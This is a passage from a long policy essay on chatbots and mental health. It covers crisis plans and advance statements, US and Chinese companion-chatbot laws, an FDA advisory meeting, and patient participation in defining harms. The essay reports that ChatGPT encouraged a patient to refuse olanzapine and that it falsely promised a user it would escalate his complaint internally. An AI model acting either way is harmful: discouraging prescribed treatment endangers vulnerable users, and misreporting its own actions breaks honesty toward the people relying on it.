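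In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, partly because of the chatbot's advice. Doctors judged that he lacked capacity to consent to admission, meaning he was unable to make that decision, and detained him. On the ward he agreed to take the drug, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". Two weeks later he was calmer and went home, agreeing to keep the restriction. He then entered a private unit and refused olanzapine again. Doctors there judged that he had the capacity to refuse it and stopped the drug, and he recovered without it. He later wrote of the episode, "I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever".

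Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause than the chatbot. But the case shows how much depends on when a patient is asked for his opinion. Doctors did not let him decide about admission, but some weeks later they accepted his refusal of olanzapine. His opinion of ChatGPT also changed. If people had followed his opinion during the episode, he would have kept talking to it, while letting the doctors decide gives them the authority that psychiatric survivors dispute. His opinion after recovery seems fairer, but it came too late to guide anyone, and a survivor might add that patients learn to agree with their doctors to get out of hospital. He also had an opinion before he fell ill, but nobody had asked for it.

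### Plans written while well

An advance statement records what a person wants to happen if she later becomes too unwell to judge or explain it. *Preventing compulsory admission to psychiatric inpatient care through psycho-education* traces one form, the "crisis card", to the voluntary sector, which used it as an advocacy tool. A card might name people the patient trusts, her medication, and treatments that have helped or failed. Longer plans often list warning signs of a relapse. A directive can also name someone to make decisions for the patient (Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues, *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, 2025).

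A joint crisis plan is an advance statement that the patient writes with her care team. *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment* (Barrett, Waheed and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked in England. A senior mental health nurse met the patient and her care coordinator and showed them a list of things the patient could include. At least a week later, they met again with her psychiatrist, and a friend or relative if she wanted, and agreed on the text. Nine months later, the nurse asked whether the patient wanted to change anything.

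Most of these plans have little legal force. In England a patient can make a binding "advance decision" to refuse a treatment, but doctors who detain her under the Mental Health Act can override it. Joint crisis plans are not legally binding. American law on directives varies by state.

In a self-binding directive, the patient instead asks staff in advance to admit or treat her even if she objects at the time. A woman who has ruined herself financially in two manic episodes might ask staff to step in as soon as she stops sleeping and starts spending. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that researchers in London, Berlin and Amsterdam interviewed service users, relatives and professionals about these directives and concluded that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. That conclusion rests on interviews and published arguments, so it doesn't show how patients fare.

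### What the trials found

Researchers have mostly tested whether plans prevent compulsory admission to hospital. In the first English trial of joint crisis plans, doctors used the Mental Health Act on 13% of patients with a plan and 27% of those without one over 15 months.

The larger trial that followed did not confirm this. It randomly assigned 569 people with relapsing psychotic illness to have a joint crisis plan or to continue with usual care. Diana Rose, the service-user researcher behind VOICE, was one of the investigators. Over 18 months, 18% of the crisis-plan group and 20% of the usual-care group had a compulsory admission (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.38). The interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 30% to 15%, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

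More favourably, patients with plans in that trial had somewhat better relationships with staff. Comparing ethnic groups, Barrett and colleagues also estimated at least a 90% probability that the plans were cost-effective for Black patients, though not for white or Asian patients. Black patients made up only 22% of the sample, so this finding needs to be tested in a separate trial.

Staff may be part of the reason for the null result, since a plan can do little if the psychiatrist on duty ignores it. *Advance decision-making in mental health* reports that clinicians' engagement in the trial varied. Some clinicians elsewhere felt that they already shared decisions with patients, or doubted that patients would make realistic choices.

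*Crisis-planning interventions for people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder* (Molyneaux, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled five trials, including both English ones. Crisis plans reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25% (95% confidence interval 7% to 39%) but had no clear effect on voluntary admissions or on admissions overall. Plans may therefore do more to change how people enter hospital than to keep them out, which still matters to somebody who dreads being detained. A less favourable review, *Zero Tolerance for Coercion*, describes a pooled analysis of six trials of shared decision-making, including crisis plans, that found only a weak link with fewer compulsory admissions.

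One of the five trials that Molyneaux and colleagues pooled tested support similar to what a chatbot might offer. Psychologists taught patients to recognise their own warning signs, helped them write crisis cards, and then telephoned them every four weeks to check for the signs. But 33% of these patients dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, so this trial's result is the least reliable of the five.

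In a later French trial, patients wrote their plans with peer workers, who have experienced mental illness themselves. All 394 participants had been compulsorily admitted in the previous year, according to Medical Xpress' *Psychiatric advance directives effective for mental disorders* (2022). MDedge's *Advance directives for psychiatric care reduce compulsory admissions* (2022) reports that those who worked with a peer had 42% fewer compulsory admissions over the next year than those in usual care. They also had milder symptoms and scored higher on recovery and empowerment. The French and English trials differed in too many ways to credit the peers with the whole difference in results, but the French result shows that a plan can work without a psychiatrist helping to write it.

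All of these plans relied on people to carry them out. If the plans worked partly by improving trust between patients and staff, software that follows the same instructions may not have the same effect.

### A clinical plan and a survivors' map

Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist who co-wrote the case report, wants to extend advance statements to chatbots. He and his colleagues proposed this in a 2025 preprint, *Delusions by design*, and published a later version in The Lancet Psychiatry in March 2026. As Sapatkin (2025) describes the preprint's proposal in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, a patient, ideally with a clinician, would write standing instructions for the AI system. The instructions would list the themes of her past delusions and her early warning signs, and would permit the AI to "gently intervene" if these came back. She could also write an "anchoring message" to herself,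 which the chatbot would show her when she seemed to be losing touch with reality.

The preprint calls for urgent trials of such "digital advance statements" and for service users and clinicians to design them together. Sim reports in *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots* that the published paper repeats the call for joint design.

Sascha Altman DuBrul replied that survivors had already done this. DuBrul, now a therapist, co-founded the Icarus Project, a radical mental health network that began meeting in 2002. He doesn't deny that people lose their judgement in a crisis. In *The Machine Will Never Say I’m Losing You*, published in The Ideas Letter, he recalls lecturing to trainee psychiatrists at Bellevue Hospital in New York. Two weeks later he was back in handcuffs, after smashing satellite dishes on a roof because he thought he was intercepting alien transmissions. Some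 of the trainees from his lecture took notes on his case.

The Icarus Project developed T-MAPs (Transformative Mutual Aid Practices), documents that people write while well and give to those close to them. The writer answers questions such as what she is like when most alive, what drags her down, whom she trusts, and how others can tell she is getting into trouble. DuBrul argues that a digital advance statement is a clinical tool for use within the existing system of care, whereas people who consider that system part of the problem designed the T-MAP for one another.

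He therefore wants users to control the tool as well as the text. He is building Ariadne, which he describes as a local AI tool under community control. The people who depend on it would decide what it does and what it refuses to do. He imagines a language model that would run on a person's own computer, hold her T-MAP, and send nothing to a company. At two in the morning, when she can't remember what her T-MAP says, the tool would ask her the questions she had said she wanted to hear and point her back to the people she had named.

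DuBrul has good evidence for saying that survivors came first, since even a psychiatric trial report attributes crisis cards to the voluntary sector. He also has reason to worry about co-optation, because he watched institutions adopt the Icarus Project's language without its politics. The French trial supports his belief that peers can help write a good plan.

He is less fair in calling Morrin's proposal top-down, since the patient would write the instructions and the anchoring message herself. ISPS-US's *Hamilton Morrin*, a short biography, says that Morrin works with lived-experience partners, including the Human Line Project. Morrin and his colleagues also want to find out whether the plans work, while DuBrul cites no trial of T-MAPs. Still, "co-design" can mean anything from an equal vote to a chance to comment on a finished form.

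The two proposals would differ most in what they let a user write. Suppose a woman has heard her grandmother's voice for years and finds it comforting. In a T-MAP, she could ask the chatbot to talk with her about what the voice means and to raise concerns only if she stopped eating. A clinician helping her with a digital advance statement might want to list the voice itself as a warning sign. If she refused, someone would have to decide whose version the chatbot followed.

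DuBrul has doubts about his plan. He writes that community technology tends either to stay tiny or to grow until the dominant model absorbs it, and that unpaid work wears out the people who run it. He also describes a woman with a diagnosis of schizophrenia whose speech most people can't follow. She told him that ChatGPT understands her and that she feels heard for the first time in her life. He can't dismiss this, but he worries that ChatGPT's endless patience could draw her away from people who love her. A model on her own laptop could carry the same risk, because it could be just as patient and agreeable.

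Some users of AI companions also say they already do what Morrin proposes. *We Build Around It*, an essay from a community called Digital Haven, describes "living safety protocols" that people write with their companions. These include safe words, steps to take if things get worse, and permission for the companion to refuse or contradict the user. The essay offers no evidence that the protocols prevent harm, and it quotes AI companions as evidence of their own value. But it usefully points out that a chatbot that suddenly tells an attached user to take a break may seem to be rejecting her. If she then apologises for talking too much and the chatbot assures her that it loves talking to her, she may end up more attached. The essay favours checks from outside the conversation because "you cannot ask the bar to cut you off". If that is right, it is a problem for both Morrin's and DuBrul's plans,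 which rely on a chatbot to intervene.

### One rule through one episode

Consider a hypothetical translator, Ana, who has had two manic episodes. In both she slept less and less and came to believe that she had been chosen for a mission. While well, she gives her chatbot this rule:

> If I write to you after 2 a.m. three nights running and tell you I've been chosen for something, stop discussing the idea. Show me my message and ask if I've slept. If I haven't, offer to text my sister.

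Her message to herself reads: "You were this certain in 2023 and you lost the flat. Ring Marta before you do anything."

Ana made the signal depend on two things because she sometimes works late and sometimes jokes about destiny. The software can check the time, but it has to interpret what she writes. On the third night she tells the chatbot that she alone can translate a language hidden in birdsong, and asks for help with a resignation letter. The chatbot shows her the message, asks about sleep and offers to text Marta. It doesn't discuss the birdsong or write the letter. The warning is in her own words and mentions something she remembers, so she may take it better than a standard notice, though nobody has tested this.

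Suppose that she replies that a frightened woman wrote the rule, that she is no longer that woman, and that she revokes it.

If the chatbot cancels the rule at once, the plan fails on the kind of night she wrote it for. If it refuses, software is overruling an adult it can't examine. She might be well, and asking because she has fallen out with Marta or is writing a novel about a prophet. A doctor who doubted her capacity could question her, talk to her family and see her again the next day.

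A delay seems the best compromise, provided that Ana chose it herself, because her prior consent is what justifies restricting her. While well, she could specify that cancelling the rule takes effect only after 72 hours. During that time the chatbot would still help her with her invoices and look up trains, but it would not discuss the mission. If she still wanted to cancel after three days, the rule would end even if she were still ill, because a company should not be able to hold her to it indefinitely.

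This is a much weaker restraint than a self-binding directive, which can lead to someone being admitted to hospital. Ana can escape the rule more easily, by closing the window and opening another company's chatbot, which has no record of Marta. That also makes the rule easier to justify.

### Errors and privacy

A personal plan should produce a smaller share of false alarms than a search through all of a company's users. Most alarms from the detector imagined earlier for emotional reliance were false. Suppose Ana is manic for 30 days in three years, and a detector with the same error rates checks her conversations every day. It misses one case in 15 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it would flag 28 of her manic days and about 11 of the other 1,065. Most of its alarms would be right, because she is much more likely than the average user to become manic. But a message about losing her flat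 would still appear on about 11 ordinary days, and she might switch the plan off while well.

Real detectors may do worse. Sapatkin notes that, according to the preprint, delusional content can escape a chatbot's safeguards when it builds up gradually. In a 2026 study covered by Psychiatric News, every version of ChatGPT tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts more often than the researchers considered acceptable. OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by then, and recent models are much less likely to reinforce delusions.

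A chatbot may also claim to have carried out a plan when it hasn't. After Allan Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him for weeks, he asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI. Adler found that it falsely promised to escalate the matter internally. It could also tell Ana that it had texted Marta when it hadn't. Ordinary software should therefore send the text and keep a record, so that Ana and Marta can check.

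The plan is also a short psychiatric history that includes Ana's past delusions, what happened in 2023 and her sister's number. Thieves could steal it from a company's servers, and a court might order the company to hand it over. DuBrul's local model would avoid most of this risk, but it would have no access to what Ana wrote to ChatGPT, and no outsider would know if it failed. DuBrul also mentions MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members own and govern their health data. A similar organisation could hold people's plans and release only the rules a chatbot needs.

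### People without a plan

Ana could write her rule because she knew what her episodes were like. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Most of them were in their first psychotic episode, so they had no past delusions to list.

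However, 24 of these 28 patients had already received outpatient mental health treatment, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. A therapist treating someone for depression could have suggested a simpler plan that names a person to call and describes what a bad week looks like. Bergson and colleagues suggest that clinicians should routinely ask about AI use, and that conversation would be a natural time to offer such a plan.

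That would not have helped the man who thought he had a perfected brain, because he had no psychiatric history. Only something offered to every user could have reached him. *We Build Around It* proposes a compulsory first conversation, timed so that nobody can click through it. The conversation would warn people that the system tends to agree with them and that they should pause when it says something that makes them feel very good. A company could also ask for a trusted contact then. Most people would probably leave it blank, since even in research projects only about 30% to 50% of eligible patients complete an advance plan.

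Personal limits also can't show whether a chatbot is safe. If one user forbids talk of special missions and another asks for it, a chatbot could obey both and help the second become delusional. A regulator comparing two companies would learn only whether each had followed its users' instructions. Companies might even defend themselves by arguing that an injured user could have set a limit and didn't.

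Personal plans therefore need a common minimum standard. One rule could be that a chatbot should never discourage someone from taking prescribed medication, as ChatGPT did with the olanzapine. But some survivors want help to come off psychiatric drugs, and they would see even this rule as imposing psychiatry's views through the chatbot. Ana's plan lets her decide how a chatbot treats her within whatever minimum applies, but it gives her no say in setting that minimum.

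## Laws and standards bodies: who gets a seat

Legislators have already begun to set that minimum. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like answers, can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions for uses such as customer service. The psychological harms it names are suicidal ideation, suicide and self-harm; it doesn't mention dependence or delusions.

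An operator's duty to help an individual user starts when that person expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must then refer them to a crisis service. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't specify which methods qualify or who decides.

From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made, and the office will publish the data. The number will be hard to interpret because a company that reports 10,000 referrals may have many suicidal users or a detector that reacts to any mention of death. A case like the one in Chandra and colleagues' survey, where a person asked for help with alcohol and got a suicide hotline, would also count as a referral. The law limits the reports to referral counts and descriptions of protocols, so a company that asked people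 whether the referral helped couldn't include their answers.

New York acted first, with a May 2025 law that covers only suicidal ideation and self-harm (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025). A parallel bill would also have covered physical and financial harm to other people (LegiPlex, *New York Assembly Bill A06767*, 2025). The enacted law requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal users and refer them to help, but it doesn't require them to report anything. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law, but users get no right to sue under it.

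New York also requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, shown at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the state legislator Alex Bores says the reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for an AI. So at least one lawmaker wanted to discourage attachment, although the law does not describe it as a harm. The reminder may do little for the many attached users who already know they are not talking to a human.

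### Dependence enters the law

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states, including California and New York, that had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Washington's and Oregon's laws address more than suicide. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares them with California's.

Washington's law bars companies from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on children. These include excessive praise meant to create attachment, simulated loneliness when a child wants to leave, and outputs designed to promote "exclusive reliance" on the chatbot for emotional support "or similar forms of inappropriate emotional dependence". If a fifteen-year-old says she is going to bed and her companion chatbot replies that it will be miserable without her, the company may have broken the law whether or not she is dependent. Nobody needs to diagnose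 her to establish a violation, which is an advantage over OpenAI's definition, which is based on the user's behaviour.

But Washington doesn't define "inappropriate" in the phrase "inappropriate emotional dependence". In its *Written Comments on WA SB 5984* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association, complained about "subjective definitions" in the Senate's version of the bill. It wanted a clearer definition of a companion chatbot, and it has an obvious interest in narrow rules. Its complaint applies even better to "inappropriate", which a court may one day have to interpret without knowing what any user considers appropriate.

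Oregon's law uses almost the same phrase for something else. It requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating emotional dependence on a child, so the chatbot is the one that appears dependent. Both laws would probably prohibit the bedtime message, but a researcher counting violations of each would be counting different things.

China's rules go further. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes the draft that regulators published for public comment in December 2025. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks the authorities identified. According to Xinhua (2026), platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. A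 platform could therefore restrict an adult who is content to talk to her AI companion for hours.

| Rule | Psychological harm it names | What triggers a duty | What companies must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Suicidal ideation, suicide, self-harm | The user expresses it | Suicidal ideation, by "evidence-based methods"; yearly referrals |
| New York, 2025 | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | The user expresses it | No reporting |
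| Washington, 2026 | The same, with eating disorders; for children, "inappropriate emotional dependence" | The user expresses it; for children, the chatbot's design or output | Yearly referrals |
| Oregon, 2026 | Suicidal or self-harm ideation and intent; for children, simulated dependence and guilt | The user expresses it; for children, the chatbot's output | Yearly referrals |
| China, 2026 | Emotional dependency, psychological harm | Distress, crisis or excessive use | Signs of emotional distress |

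The American laws protect adults much less than children. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* cited lawsuits about adults and asked Washington's legislators to extend the ban on manipulative techniques to everyone, but the ban in the final law protects only minors. An adult such as Allan Brooks would have received little more than a periodic reminder that ChatGPT wasn't human.

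### Who asked for these laws

Parents had the clearest influence. Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, campaigned for SB 243 alongside its author, Senator Steve Padilla. In Washington, the governor requested that state's bill, and OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026) mentions that he is a parent. Slides from the state's technology agency, WaTech (2025), cite parents' testimony to the US Senate and a children's charity's safety tests with teenage accounts.

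Researchers and companies took part too. William Agnew, who studies how chatbots respond to people in crisis, testified first at one Washington hearing, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*. Adults who had been harmed by a chatbot, or who valued their chatbot companions, are much harder to find in these accounts, though some may have testified or written in.

That mix of people helps explain the laws. A bereaved parent can describe a death and what the chatbot said before it, and nobody disputes that the death was a harm. Legislators can act on that without deciding whether a lonely adult's attachment is good for him. But Washington's law now contains a term that requires a judgement about attachment, and its drafters had heard mostly about children. The bill the House passed, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026),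 at least acknowledges that companions may offer "accessible emotional support".

Neither California's law nor New York's gives users a role in deciding what its terms mean. Oregon's law requires companies to follow "clinical best practices and expertise" when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Clinicians are sensible advisers on this, but people who have talked to a chatbot while suicidal would also know which replies after a referral made them end the conversation.

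### One seat without a vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. On 6 November its Digital Health Advisory Committee met for a day to discuss how the agency should judge such products. The meeting did not cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, although far more people confide in them.

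The transcript of FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists a chair, nine voting members and one consumer representative, Melissa Clarkson. Clarkson, an assistant professor of biomedical informatics, said she became a patient advocate after a medical area deeply affected her family more than ten years earlier. She did not say that she or her family had used a mental health chatbot.

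Under the FDA's published charter, consumer representatives cannot vote on recommendations. This made little difference at the meeting, because the minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record no vote. The committee gave advice, which the agency generally follows but does not have to. Clarkson could still raise questions, and she asked whether the developer, the clinician or the patient would be responsible when an authorised device harmed someone. A guest expert answered that it should mainly be the developer.

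Members of the public gave sixteen presentations. At least six came from technology companies, some of which wanted faster approval or lighter rules. Sneha Dave spoke for Generation Patient, an organisation of young people with chronic conditions, and asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. A mother described her son's gaming addiction. The minutes don't describe any speaker as someone a chatbot had helped or harmed, though people speaking professionally don't always mention this.

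The FDA built the discussion around an imaginary patient with depression who had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try a chatbot. One public speaker, the president of a health research centre, predicted that patients who avoid therapy wouldn't heed warnings on the product. She may be right, but many real people fit the FDA's description, and a few of them could have told the committee why they avoid therapy and what sort of warning they would read.

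Committee members wanted trials to include patients' own reports and measures of daily functioning, and they wanted patients as well as clinicians to have a way to report harm. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also lists "unhealthy parasocial relationships" (one-sided bonds, such as a fan's with a celebrity) among the risks, but it doesn't specify what would make one unhealthy.

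Two speakers at the meeting also gave reasons to doubt reminders, the most common remedy in these laws. A representative of the American Psychiatric Association said that people often ignore frequent alerts, and a cardiologist on the committee argued that reminders alone can't stop people from trusting a machine too much. New York's requirement for a notice every three hours had taken effect that same week.

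### How fatigue got into arthritis trials

Patients have changed a standards body's choice of outcomes in at least one field, rheumatology. OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology) is an international group that meets every two years or so to agree on what clinical trials should measure. At its first conference, in 1992, professionals settled on a core set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis. It included swollen and tender joints, pain, disability and blood tests for inflammation, but not fatigue.

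Ten years later, eleven patients attended OMERACT's sixth conference, in Australia. They told the researchers that fatigue was one of the worst parts of the disease and that nobody was measuring it in trials. Researchers could record a drug as a success if it eased a woman's joint symptoms, even if it left her too exhausted to work.

Their testimony was not enough for OMERACT, which accepts a measure only if it captures what it is supposed to, can distinguish people who have improved from people who haven't, and is practical to use. Researchers spent the next four years collecting evidence. They interviewed patients, who described an exhaustion unlike ordinary tiredness. They also reviewed existing questionnaires to see which were sound, and checked whether fatigue scores changed with treatment and added anything to the existing measures.

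In 2006, participants at the eighth conference, in Malta, agreed that future rheumatoid arthritis trials should measure fatigue alongside the core set whenever possible. The rheumatologist John Kirwan and colleagues published the recommendation in 2007, with patients among the co-authors. In 2008, the European and American rheumatology societies included fatigue in their joint advice on reporting trials.

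Researchers had been publishing on fatigue in arthritis since the 1990s, but it was added to the list only after patients raised the question and professionals helped them answer it by the professionals' own standards of evidence. The patients' influence is therefore unusually easy to trace.

The OMERACT conference also had to change. Maarten de Wit, a patient who became a researcher, evaluated it with colleagues in 2013, using its documents and 32 interviews. Patients started in a single discussion group and later took part in every area of the conference and in research between meetings. They received a glossary and introductory sessions, but interviewees still described difficulty establishing equal relationships with the professionals.

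Hardly any patient would have objected to adding fatigue to a list, because it took nothing away from anyone. Chatbot users will often lack that advantage, since any threshold a committee set for "inappropriate" dependence would disappoint some of them.

### What a workable seat needs

Suppose Washington appointed a committee of twelve to say when emotional dependence is inappropriate, and to advise on whether the rule should cover adults.

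The committee would need several users, because one person can't speak both for those who feel harmed and for those who don't. Four seems a reasonable minimum: two people who say a chatbot harmed them, one who is content with an AI companion and one who gave one up. A relative should have a separate seat. The state could advertise through clinics, user forums and a random survey, then draw names from those who qualify. Companies and individual campaigns should have no part in choosing them. Members who become unwell will need deputies, as they would on any committee that meets for years.

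The state should pay users the same daily rate as the psychiatrists. Otherwise the seats will go to people who can afford to take unpaid days off, or whose employers send them. The payment could reduce some members' disability benefits, so the organisers need to resolve this before the first meeting.

Training should cover the few technical ideas the decisions depend on. A member who understands false alarms, for example, can question a company's count of dependent users. The professionals need training too, perhaps an afternoon with users who explain what they were getting from the chatbot.

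None of this helps if the members can't see the evidence. They can't tell from referral counts whether a detector works. They need its error rates, examples of flagged and unflagged conversations that users have agreed to share, and a chance to test the product. At the FDA meeting, two researchers from MIT proposed that companies provide an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could simulate crises and help design safety tests. They wanted this involvement to be mandatory. A user who spent three weeks in a spiral would probably think of test conversations that an engineer wouldn't.

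Users should have votes, but their influence will depend on the voting rules. OMERACT now looks for at least 70% agreement before it endorses something, which on a committee of twelve means nine votes. Four users who all objected could therefore block a definition, but three could not. Since users will often disagree with one another, the committee should also have to answer any user member's objection in writing, giving its evidence, before a definition takes effect. The objector would then know what became of the objection, unlike most people who commented on DSM-5, and the next committee or a court could judge the committee's reasons.

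Keeping the seats independent of vendors is hard. Screening committee members for financial conflicts and asking public speakers to disclose theirs, as the FDA did, is a good start. The state should also fund the seats from taxes or a levy on all companies, so that no single company can withdraw the money. Company advisory councils can't substitute for these seats, because the company picks the members and can ignore them.

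Users can have conflicts of interest too. Someone who is suing OpenAI stands to gain from a broad definition of harm, but may also be among the best-informed people. Excluding every litigant would remove many of those with the worst experiences. It would be better for the committee to let litigants serve, publish their interest, and have them step aside when it discusses the company they are suing. A contented user whose AI companion depends on one firm's goodwill should disclose that as well.

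### Cost, delay and who speaks for whom

Expense is the easiest objection to answer. Four members who each worked fifteen days a year at $800 a day would cost $48,000. Even if deputies, travel and training doubled that, the total would be less than the $105,000 New York can seek from one company for a week of violations. Staff time is the larger burden, because someone has to prepare readable papers and answer objections properly.

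Delay is a more serious objection. The work on fatigue took four years, while OpenAI replaced a model's behaviour in seven weeks. A state that waited four years to define dependence would be regulating products that no longer existed. But legislators can adopt a provisional definition with an expiry date and let the committee revise it. They also have more time than the objection suggests. California allowed more than twenty months between the signing of SB 243 and the first referral reports, and Washington and Oregon each left about nine months before their laws took effect, long enough for a committee to meet several times. For suicide, where nearly everyone agrees on the harm, the rule should come before the consultation.

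Four people can't represent everyone who uses a chatbot, and this is the hardest objection to giving users seats. The people who volunteer will tend to have strong feelings, and those who serve for long may start to think like the professionals around them, so terms should be limited and staggered. How much this matters depends on the task. The eleven patients in Australia weren't a representative sample either, but they could still notice that something was missing, and researchers could then check whether other patients agreed. Four users aren't enough to decide how much attachment is too much, because another four might draw the line elsewhere. For that decision, the committee should commission a broad survey of current and former users, and the user members should help write the questions. If it finds users deeply divided, the committee could limit the rule to what companies do, such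 as making a child feel guilty for going to bed, and leave adults to judge their own attachments.

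## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Users had some part in all eight cases, but they rarely had the final word on a definition that applied to anybody else.

| Case | Who wrote the definition | Users' place on the participation scale | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery as a goal | Former patients first, then a rehabilitation professional and federal officials | Between consultation and shared decisions | Policy stopped requiring symptoms to disappear; forced treatment stayed |
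| Recovery as a score | Research teams, some led by service users | From consultation to control, depending on the scale | Better questions about wards; co-optation, including early discharge |
| Diagnosis in DSM-5 and ICD-11 | Committees of professionals | Consultation | Some names and new categories, hardly any thresholds |
| Emotional reliance | OpenAI, with clinicians as reviewers | Supplying data | ChatGPT's replies and OpenAI's safety tests |
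| Reported harm from chatbots | Mostly researchers; the Human Line Project for "spirals" | Mostly supplying data; control within their own group | New categories that no company has to use |
| Disputed attachment | Companies and experts, over users' objections | Consultation at most, as customers | Luka and OpenAI each restored a product; OpenAI later retired GPT-4o |
| Advance statements | The person concerned, often with a clinician or peer | Shared decisions or control | Probably fewer compulsory admissions; untested with chatbots |
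| Chatbot laws | Legislators, after campaigns by parents | Consultation at most | Duties on suicide, and in some places on dependence |

Users had most control over definitions that applied only to themselves, such as a personal crisis plan, and least over definitions that professionals used to classify other people. The main exception is VOICE, the ward questionnaire that service-user researchers wrote. But VOICE assesses wards rather than patients, so no patient could lose a benefit or her liberty because of how another patient worded it. Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that users have a better chance of defining what a chatbot does wrong than of defining which users are unwell.

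### What the disputes have in common

In both disputes, outsiders decide what an inner experience amounts to. They have less access to that experience in the case of chatbots, since a psychiatrist can ask a woman what a voice she hears means to her, while OpenAI's software can only read what a user types. Outsiders are sometimes right, though. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found that teenagers who use companion chatbots described dependence less by how often they used the chatbot than by what had become secondary to it, which is close to OpenAI's criterion. But some also described the work of remembering things for a companion that kept forgetting them, which someone looking for lost friends or missed homework would not think to ask about.

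People also discount what the affected person says because of the condition they think she has. A patient who says she is well may be told that she lacks insight, and a GPT-4o user who says she isn't dependent may be told that dependent people always say so. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, describe how this can trap patients. Those who know the system hide psychotic symptoms for fear of detention, so a psychiatrist may conclude that a patient who mentions them is too ill to hide them. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, point out a similar double standard for chatbots. When a researcher doubts that attachment to AI is a mistake, people treat it as part of a debate, but they treat a user who says the same thing as an example of the problem.

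Finally, other people act on the category once somebody applies it. Crichton and colleagues describe a former nun who had burned incense at home for years to drive away evil spirits. A workman noticed the smoke damage, the police contacted mental health services, and doctors detained her as psychotic. A tribunal later decided that her beliefs fitted her religion and ended the detention. When ChatGPT flags a conversation as emotional and switches to another model, the consequence is far smaller, but the user cannot appeal to a tribunal.

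Bye and Kuhlmann think that such categories can also be self-confirming. In their account, institutions warn people that feeling close to a chatbot is a sign of confusion, so contented users keep quiet. Researchers then hear mostly from unhappy users, and companies design products on the assumption that healthy people don't get attached. This is plausible, and some of the teenagers worried that others would see them as morally lesser for relying on AI. But tens of thousands of public posts defending GPT-4o suggest that many contented users do speak up.

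### Who is being wrongly disbelieved?

In 2007, the philosopher Miranda Fricker developed the concept of epistemic injustice for this kind of complaint, defining it as a wrong done to someone as a knower. She distinguished two kinds. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes a speaker less than she deserves because of prejudice against her group, as when a white police officer refuses to believe that a Black driver owns his car. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the concepts to make sense of what is happening to them. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, a woman could know that something was wrong at work but be unable to explain it to others, or fully to herself.

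Some people deserve to be doubted, and Crichton and colleagues give the example of a known liar. Doubt is unjust when it rests on a stereotype instead of on evidence about the speaker. In one of their cases, a young man on a psychiatric ward in Munich truthfully said he was related to the Soviet leader, and the consultant took this for a delusion of grandeur.

Some psychiatrists think the concept of epistemic injustice does more harm than good in a clinic. Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, object that a few striking stories don't show how psychiatrists usually behave, and that good practice already requires them to check surprising claims with relatives and against records. They also argue that a psychiatric diagnosis differs from race or gender because it sometimes affects how reliable a person is. A depressed man in an emergency department might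 deny having tried to kill himself, but have marks around his neck and a nearly toxic level of paracetamol in his blood. A doctor who simply believed him would be failing him. Kious and colleagues fear that doctors who worry about seeming unjust will stop questioning such claims.

Radoilska and Foreman (2023) reply in *Epistemic justice is both a legitimate and an integral goal of psychiatry* that doctors commit the injustice when they dismiss evidence, for example by treating a source as unreliable without good reason. Nobody is asking them to ignore evidence. So the marks on the man's neck are a fair reason to doubt him, but his diagnosis alone would not be. Kious and colleagues are right that a handful of cases can't show how common the injustice is, but they seem to misread the argument when they worry that doctors would have to believe everything.

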